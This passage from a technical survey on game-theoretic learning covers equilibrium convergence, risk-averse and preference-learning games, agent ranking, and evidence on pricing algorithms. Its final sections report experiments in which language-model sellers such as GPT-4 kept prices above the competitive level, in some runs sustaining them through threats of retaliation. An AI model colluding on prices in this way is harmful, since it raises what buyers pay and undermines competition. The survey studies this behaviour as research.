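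In two of the games, the authors simulated learning with step size 0.05 from starting points near the equilibrium. The eigenvalues in one of them were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. A deviation along the eigenvector for −0.21 grows by about 1% per step, so it doubles roughly every 66 steps. With smaller steps the players still leave the equilibrium, but more slowly. From different starting points they settled into the same cycle. Their average parameters did not converge to the equilibrium, whereas in the circling game of the sixth section the players' average position is the equilibrium.

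Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) later showed that policy gradient methods can find the equilibrium of linear-quadratic games with any number of players. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) describes this result as global convergence of natural policy gradient in games with a finite number of rounds. Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how the parameters affect behaviour. The counterexamples don't contradict this result because they use plain gradient steps and games that never end.

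### Resting points in Markov games

Linear-quadratic games are a special case of Markov games, in which the players' joint actions determine both their current costs and the probabilities of the next state. In 2025, Ian Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games, in which a player's cost can be any convex function of how often each combination of state and the player's own action occurs. Such costs can encourage an agent to explore widely or imitate an expert.

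The cost is convex in these frequencies but not in the policies that produce them. Even so, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) prove in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* that if every state has a positive probability of being the initial state, a player who cannot lower their cost to first order is already playing a best response among all policies. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles that a projected gradient step leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's theorem shows that one exists, as it did for convex costs in the second section.

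Reaching an equilibrium is harder. Barakat and colleagues guarantee convergence only for games with a potential. With exact gradients, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. If the players estimate gradients from their own play, the amount of data needed is of order 1/ε⁵, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses the convergence of independent policy gradient in games where each player controls a separate state and a potential exists only approximately.

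### Hidden monotonicity

In some games, the network between parameters and actions is the only source of non-convexity. A game is hidden monotone if it is monotone in the players' outputs and each player's outputs depend only on that player's own parameters. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, change the gradient step to exploit this. Player i's update is

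θ_i ← θ_i − h(M_iᵀM_i)⁺ M_iᵀF_i,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. Because M_i(M_iᵀM_i)⁺M_iᵀ is the identity when M_i has full row rank, the outputs move by −hF_i, up to an error of order h². They therefore do gradient play in the monotone game, although the players adjust only parameters. Each player needs only their own gradient and the derivatives of their own network.

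Sakos and colleagues assume that:

- the outputs can come arbitrarily close to every point of a closed convex set;
- M_i has full row rank everywhere, so that a player can always move their outputs in any direction, which requires at least as many parameters as outputs;
- the singular values of M_i, which measure how strongly changes in the parameters affect the outputs, stay between two positive constants.

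Under these assumptions the rates are nearly the same as for players who choose actions directly:

| Game in the outputs | Gradients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | noisy | gap of the average output falls as ln t/√t |
| Strongly monotone | noisy | average squared distance falls as 1/t |
| Strongly monotone | exact | geometric |

The first row is of limited use, because there is no efficient way in general to find parameters that produce the average output.

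D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024) show in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* that the assumptions contradict one another. The proofs use a bounded set of outputs, but a single output with a slope of at least σ > 0 everywhere grows without limit as the parameter does. D'Orazio and colleagues prove the same for networks with many outputs. Sigmoids and softmax, the usual way to turn a network's scores into probabilities, have bounded outputs and so violate the slope assumption. The rates could still hold while the parameters stay in a region where M_i is well behaved, but a proof would have to show that they stay there.

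The method did work in tests by Sakos and colleagues on two games where the outputs were probabilities. Both games had added costs that made them strongly monotone in the outputs. In matching pennies, the modified step converged geometrically, while plain gradient play was slower and more erratic. In the El Farol game, each of 30 players uses a five-parameter network to choose the probability of visiting a bar that may be crowded. Over 100 random starts, the modified step converged geometrically, while plain gradient play never reached the equilibrium.

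D'Orazio and colleagues replace the modified step with ordinary network training. In each round, any standard optimiser trains the network towards the target z − ηF(z), where z is the network's current outputs and η is a step size. The network need not fit the target exactly. Suppose each round reduces the squared error, measured above the lowest error the network can reach, to at most α² times its starting value. The outputs then converge geometrically to the equilibrium if F is strongly monotone, the set of possible outputs is convex and contains the equilibrium in its interior, α < μ/L, and η is small enough. In the test game (3, −3), μ/L is about 0.32. With α at half that value, the distance to equilibrium is guaranteed to shrink a thousandfold within about 684 rounds, compared with 132 for exact gradient steps.

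Any α below 1 is enough in a minimisation problem, but not in a game. In the test game (1, −1), F = (x + y, y − x). If training captures only the part (y, −x), it halves the squared error in every round, so α = 1/√2, which is exactly μ/L for this game. But the players then follow the pseudo-gradient of a circling game, and they spiral outwards for every step size.

The modified step of Sakos and colleagues is one round of Gauss–Newton, a classical fitting method, applied to the same target. In matching pennies, it diverged when D'Orazio and colleagues made η ten times larger, while methods that took several smaller fitting steps could still converge. Ten gradient steps per round reached equilibrium in fewer rounds than 100 did, even though 100 left a smaller fitting error.

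### Cautious players in Markov games

If the game is not monotone even in the outputs, designers can change how the players evaluate it. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, make two such changes. Each player i adds a term to its objective, with strength ε_i, that discourages policies close to a single action. Each player also imagines an adversary who replaces the opponent's strategy with one that is worse for the player, p_i, and who is penalized for departing from the real strategy. The penalty shrinks as the player's risk aversion, τ_i, grows. An equilibrium of the changed game is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE).

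To see the effect of τ, suppose a player's payoff depends on an opponent who chooses each of two actions with probability 1/2. One action gives the player nothing and the other gives a prize. With a common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gamble is worth −(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τR)] to the player, where R is the payoff:

| τ | Value if the prize is 1 | Value if the prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|
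| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 3.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Counting the adversaries as players gives a game with four players. Player 1's slope contains −R₁p₁, where R₁ is now player 1's payoff matrix, and the slope of player 1's adversary contains R₁ᵀπ₁, where π₁ is player 1's strategy. In the monotonicity condition these terms cancel, as in any zero-sum game, so the payoffs drop out. The terms that remain come from the penalties. Player 1's strategy affects the slope of player 2's adversary, who has to stay close to it, but that adversary does not affect player 1's slope. This one-way influence resembles the test game (5, 0), and Rosen's weights help here too. With weights λ₁ and λ₂ for the two pairs, the game is monotone if

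4λ₁ε₁τ₂ > λ₂ and 4λ₂ε₂τ₁ > λ₁.

Suitable weights exist when 16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1. If both players use ε = 0.2, they need τ above 1.25. The condition does not depend on the payoff matrix, so a designer who controls the agents can satisfy it without knowing the game.

However, the RQE can be far from any Nash equilibrium. To approach one, both ε and τ would have to go to zero, but the condition requires a larger τ when ε is smaller. This is expected, because a method that worked for all payoffs and came arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium would solve a PPAD-hard problem (see the previous section). The condition does not depend on the size of the payoffs, but the RQE's distance from Nash equilibrium does, as the table shows.

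In a Markov game, the players face a small game in each state, with payoffs that combine the current reward and the expected value of future play. Strong monotonicity makes each small game's equilibrium unique and ensures that it moves by at most a constant times any change in the payoffs. Zhang and Mazumdar use this to show that repeatedly recomputing the values shrinks their error, although with the Kullback–Leibler penalty future rewards must be discounted heavily enough. Their algorithm updates the policies (the actor) quickly and the value estimates (the critic) slowly, the reverse of common practice. They prove that it converges to the RQE, at a geometric rate if the agents know the game and with explicit error bounds if they learn it from samples. The proof covers two-player games with finitely many states and actions, where the policies and values are stored in tables.

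The experiments use neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, and some use settings that violate the monotonicity condition. In a grid game about cooperation, ten risk-averse runs gave consistent learning curves, while ten risk-neutral runs varied widely and some may never have settled. In a pursuit game, two agents chase a third whose policy is fixed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

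| Algorithm | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.7 ± 2.7 |
| MAPPO | 35.5 ± 4.9 |
| MADDPG | 30.2 ± 9.5 |

The lead over MAPPO is smaller than the spread between runs, so the clearer gain is in consistency. Both chasers also receive the same reward, so this test involves no conflict between the learners.

### Preference learning

Nash learning from human feedback, a game-theoretic method for training language models that Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adds a penalty to each player's objective. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. The two probabilities sum to one, so the preference terms cancel in the monotonicity condition, and the divergence makes the equilibrium unique.

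An average win rate does not distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The preference terms then no longer cancel completely. Horwitz and colleagues prove strong monotonicity with constant β − 2λ, where λ measures the largest remaining contribution and is zero for the plain average. A more cautious risk measure therefore needs a larger β, meaning a stronger pull towards the reference model, to keep the same constant.

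This pull also shapes the equilibrium, where an answer's log probability equals its log probability under the reference model plus its risk-adjusted win rate divided by β, up to a constant. Raising this win rate by 0.2 multiplies the answer's odds by about 7.4 if β = 0.1, but by only about 1.2 if β = 1.

The theory gives each possible answer its own adjustable score, so it describes a language model's output probabilities, not its weights. It does account for the bias of order 1/m that comes from estimating a risk measure from m sampled answers, which shifts the point where learning settles. Horwitz and colleagues add a second process that estimates this bias and subtracts it. In a small simulated game with m = 15, this lowered the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. They also report that risk-adjusted training improved win rates on safety without a statistically significant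 loss in overall preference.

### Ranking agents against one another

Strong monotonicity can also help to decide which agent is best. People's combined preferences may favor agent A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no ranking fits. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a probability distribution over the agents. The payoff for choosing agent j against agent k is the share of people who prefer j minus the share who prefer k. The winners are the agents with positive probability at equilibrium, and they can differ between prompts or user groups.

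Each player also has a strongly convex penalty with constant κ, which makes the equilibrium unique. If the payoffs change by d, the equilibrium moves by at most d/κ, the bound from the third section. The same bound limits the effect of errors in the estimated payoffs. These errors matter because people usually compare only a few agents for any one prompt. Ma and colleagues therefore correct the estimates so that errors in the underlying statistical models affect the result only to second order. This guarantee concerns the learned map from prompts to equilibria, which consistently identified the top-performing agents in tests on simulated and real data.

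The added penalty can change which agents count as winners. If 55% of people prefer agent 1 to agent 2, the equilibrium without the penalty puts all probability on agent 1. With a penalty of κ/2 times the squared length of the probability vector, agent 1's probability is 1/2 + 0.05/κ, up to a maximum of 1. At κ = 0.2, agent 1's probability is 0.75, so agent 2 also counts as a winner. Agent 2 has zero probability only when κ is 0.1 or less, but a smaller κ makes the result more sensitive to errors in the data.

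## Is the equilibrium a good outcome, and do agents actually play it?

Players may be worse off at a unique equilibrium than they could be elsewhere. In the two-firm market from the first section, each firm makes 4 units at equilibrium and earns 16. If each made 3 units, the price would be 8 and each would earn 18. Players who look further ahead than gradient play assumes may also settle away from the equilibrium.

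### Why strong monotonicity does not guarantee a good outcome

F contains only the effect of each player's action on their own cost. When firm 2 sells one more unit, firm 1's cost rises by q1, but this harm appears in neither entry of F. We can therefore add any function of the other players' actions to a player's cost without changing F, μ or the equilibrium. If we add 100q2 to firm 1's cost, both firms still converge to (4, 4) at the same speed, but firm 1 now makes a large loss there.

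The same market with more firms is a less artificial example. For any number of firms, μ is 1, but the quality of the equilibrium varies widely. The table compares the firms' joint profit with the most they could earn together, and the combined gain of firms and buyers with its maximum. The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they pay.

| Firms | Joint profit, share of maximum | Combined gain of firms and buyers, share of maximum |
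|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 33% | 99% |

With more firms, the equilibrium is worse for the firms but better for society as a whole, so whether it is a good outcome depends on whose welfare we count.

If the players' total cost W is convex, we can bound the loss at equilibrium. Let E be the vector whose i-th entry is the gradient of all the *other* players' costs with respect to player i's action. The gradient of W is then F + E. For any feasible profile y, convexity and the VI at x* give

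W(x*) − W(y) ≤ ⟨F(x*) + E(x*), x* − y⟩ ≤ ⟨E(x*), x* − y⟩.

The loss is therefore small if the players hardly affect one another's costs at equilibrium. In the two-firm market, E = (4, 4), so the bound for y = (3, 3) is 8, while the true loss is 4.

For some families of games, researchers have bounded the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road and the trip takes an hour, but if half the drivers took each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 on road networks where travel times are linear in traffic.

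Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the equilibrium of a Kelly auction achieves at least three quarters of the highest possible total value. In the fourth section's example, bidders with values 2s and s receive shares of 2/3 and 1/3, for a total value of 5/3 out of a possible 2, or 83%. This bound comes from the form of the costs, not from monotonicity.

### Are learnable equilibria collectively rational?

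So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, argue that the mixed equilibria players can learn in finite games are also good in a certain sense. Players randomise in a mixed equilibrium. As the sixth section showed, the eigenvalues of J in a finite game sum to zero, so if some deviations from a mixed equilibrium shrink, others must grow. Players can stay close to the equilibrium only if every eigenvalue is purely imaginary, in which case deviations rotate.

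So and Ma's definition of stability also covers players who do not follow their exact gradients. Any small move that lowers player i's cost has the direction −H_i⁻¹F_i for some positive definite matrix H_i. Let H be the block-diagonal matrix with blocks H_i. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if all eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary for every such H, and locally uniformly stable if this also holds at every nearby profile.

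Their theorem is that a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium x* is locally strategically Pareto optimal. This means that no nearby profile x lowers

f_i(x) − f_i(x*_i, x₋ᵢ)

below zero for every player at once. The subtracted term is what player i would have paid by keeping to x*_i while the others moved, so the difference contains only effects that player i can influence.

Suppose two players have costs bxy and cxy, with an equilibrium at (0, 0). The eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are ±√(bc/(h₁h₂)), where h₁ and h₂ are positive numbers. If b and c have opposite signs, the eigenvalues are imaginary, and no joint move can lower both costs. If b = c = −1, as in the driving game from the eighth section, both drivers would gain by moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1). One eigenvalue is then positive, so players who start near (0, 0) leave it.

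The proof uses a weak form of the P-matrix test from the fourth section. When each player chooses one number, uniform stability makes the eigenvalues of every principal submatrix of J imaginary. Each principal minor is the product of these eigenvalues, and the non-zero ones come in pairs iλ and −iλ with product λ², so no principal minor is negative. So at any nearby profile, at least one player's slope and deviation do not have opposite signs, and this player does not gain.

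So and Ma also show that players near a locally uniformly stable equilibrium can learn it. If they repeatedly move part of the way towards slightly randomised best replies, their error falls as 1/√T over T rounds. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, players following some rules of this type move away from it.

The theorem covers only finite games, so the two-firm market does not contradict it. Each firm's cost curves upward in its own output, so the eigenvalues of J are 1 and 3 and deviations from equilibrium shrink. The theorem also does not cover strict equilibria, where each player has a single best action. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has such an equilibrium, both players learn to defect, although both would gain if they cooperated.

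"Collectively rational" also has a narrower meaning here than it might suggest, because an equilibrium can qualify even when another outcome is better for both players. In matching pennies, let x and y be the deviations from probability 1/2, and add 4y to player 1's cost and 4x to player 2's. Neither player can influence their own added term, so learning does not change and (0, 0) is still uniformly stable. But both players would be better off at (−1/2, −1/2), where the costs are −1 and −3, compared with 0 and 0 at the equilibrium. The two-firm equilibrium also meets So and Ma's standard. At (3, 3) firm 1 earns 18, less than the 20 it would earn by staying at 4 while firm 2 cut back to 3, so by that standard firm 1 has lost 2.

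### When players meet again

The variational inequality describes players who take the others' current actions as given. If the same firms meet every round, each can make its output depend on what its rivals did before. A strategy is then a rule for responding to past play, and there are many more equilibria.

Suppose each firm makes 3 units as long as both have always done so, and 4 units for ever after anyone deviates. A firm that deviates does best to make 4.5 units, which earns 20.25 in that round and 16 in every later round, instead of 18 every time. If a firm values profit one round later at a fraction δ of profit now, it has no reason to deviate when

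δ ≥ (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) ≈ 0.53.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of this kind for price competition and extends it to sellers who notice a deviation only with probability ρ. In the two-firm market the threshold becomes 2.25/(2.25 + 2ρ), which is 0.69 when ρ = 1/2. The threshold falls as ρ rises, so sharing data about rivals can make high prices easier to sustain.

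Producing (4, 4) in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. If both firms know which round is the last, it is the only one. In the last round they have no later rounds to consider, so they play the unique one-shot equilibrium. Knowing this, they do the same in the round before, and so on back to the first. Without a known last round, the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes are possible but not which one a given pair of learners will reach.

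### Anticipating how others learn

A player can also exploit the other's learning. Suppose firm 2 uses gradient play and firm 1 knows it. If firm 1 holds its output at 6, firm 2 gradually moves to its best reply, 3. Firm 1 then earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. This profile does not solve the VI, since firm 1's slope there is +3 and it could earn more in the current round by cutting its output. Firm 1 keeps its output at 6 because firm 2 would expand if it cut. If both firms hold their outputs at 6, the price falls to 2 and neither earns anything.

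Researchers call this kind of influence opponent shaping. In a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, each learner tries to lower the cost it will face after the other's next gradient step. Two such learners cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary gradient learners defected. But anticipation can also hurt both players. If each of the two firms expects the other to take a gradient step of size 0.1, they settle at about 4.15 units each and earn 15.3 instead of 16, because each produces more to make the other produce less.

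### Evidence from pricing algorithms

Most experiments on this question use price competition. In a standard version, two sellers with unit cost 1 offer slightly different products, and a seller who raises its price slightly loses only some of its customers. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning algorithms compete in this market. Each algorithm kept a table estimating the long-run profit of each of 15 prices, given the two prices from the last round. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly by the table. Across 1,000 sessions for each setting, the algorithms earned on average 70 to 90% of the extra profit available above the one-shot equilibrium.

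The algorithms answered a price cut with a temporary punishment and then gradually returned to high prices. When they had no memory, or cared little about the future, they priced close to the one-shot equilibrium. In one setting that the study examined in detail, the two algorithms were playing best replies to each other in about half of the sessions.

A later paper, *Artificial Collusion*, by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, disputes how far this result extends. Learning took 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting, which the paper argues is too slow to matter to a firm. It also argues that the sellers must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which would itself seem to require an agreement.

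Identical algorithms can also keep prices high without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier work in which two copies of a deterministic algorithm explore in step, so neither learns that undercutting the other is profitable. In the seventh section, firms that always experimented in the same direction reached the joint-profit outcome for the same reason. High prices may also arise because the algorithms stop exploring too soon. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting.

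Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested algorithms that learn from their own profits, like those in the seventh section. Most reached the one-shot equilibrium or a neighbouring price. High prices lasted only when all sellers used the same version of Q-learning or of UCB, a rule that favours actions it has tried less often. When sellers used different algorithms, prices fell quickly to the equilibrium. Field evidence also suggests that similarity matters. According to Keppo and colleagues, a 2024 study by Assad and others found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

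### Language models as sellers

Language models can price above the one-shot equilibrium within 300 rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran 42 duopolies of 300 rounds each in the same market, with GPT-4 setting both prices. Two versions of the instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning cooperation, and prices rose above the equilibrium under both. One version pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The other only repeated the profit goal, and it led to higher prices and profits close to the joint maximum.

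To find out why, the researchers reset sessions to an earlier round and replaced the model's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about retaliation was at least part of the cause. The main results also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' patience by telling each model how much to value future profit. They used an open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds per condition. Two patient sellers settled at a price of 1.80, while two sellers told to ignore the future settled at 1.47, the one-shot price. When a patient seller faced a short-sighted one, the average price was 1.62, although the threshold argument predicts that such a pair cannot sustain high prices.

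They also report that collusion nearly disappears with five sellers, whose price is only 3% above the competitive level. But they compare every price with 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers, even though the equilibrium price falls as more sellers enter. The last two columns of the table use the equilibrium price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Observed price | One-shot equilibrium price | Observed price above equilibrium |
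|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the price that maximises their joint profit, which is also 2.00. Prices dropped with four and five sellers but stayed well above the equilibrium. The five-seller runs had not settled after 1,000 rounds, so their final price is uncertain.

How a firm connects a language model to the market can matter more than which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the one-shot equilibrium price is close to cost. Models that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Prices fell to near the equilibrium when models saw only a summary of their own results and chose a probability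 distribution over prices every 25 or 50 rounds.

In further tests that started from the high-price set-up, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Switching from a single price to a distribution made little difference. When the models saw full records, 96 to 99% of their written plans discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6% when they saw only summaries and no rival prices. A model that cannot see its rival's prices has little basis for threatening retaliation or expecting it, so it is closer to the player that the VI describes.

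### Evidence from people

In an experiment published in 2004, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people run firms in quantity-setting markets like the two-firm one, with two to five firms in each. Some pairs colluded, and groups of three produced about the equilibrium quantity. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually settled near the equilibrium, though some produced well above it.

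An experiment published in 1999 varied what participants knew. Those who learned more about demand and costs competed less, while those who saw their rivals' quantities and profits competed more. Some participants in the second group copied whichever firm had earned the most. When the price is above cost, the firm with the largest output always earns the most, so copying it pushes output up. In the two-firm market, this would move output past the equilibrium of 4 units each towards 6 each, where the price equals cost and neither firm makes a profit.
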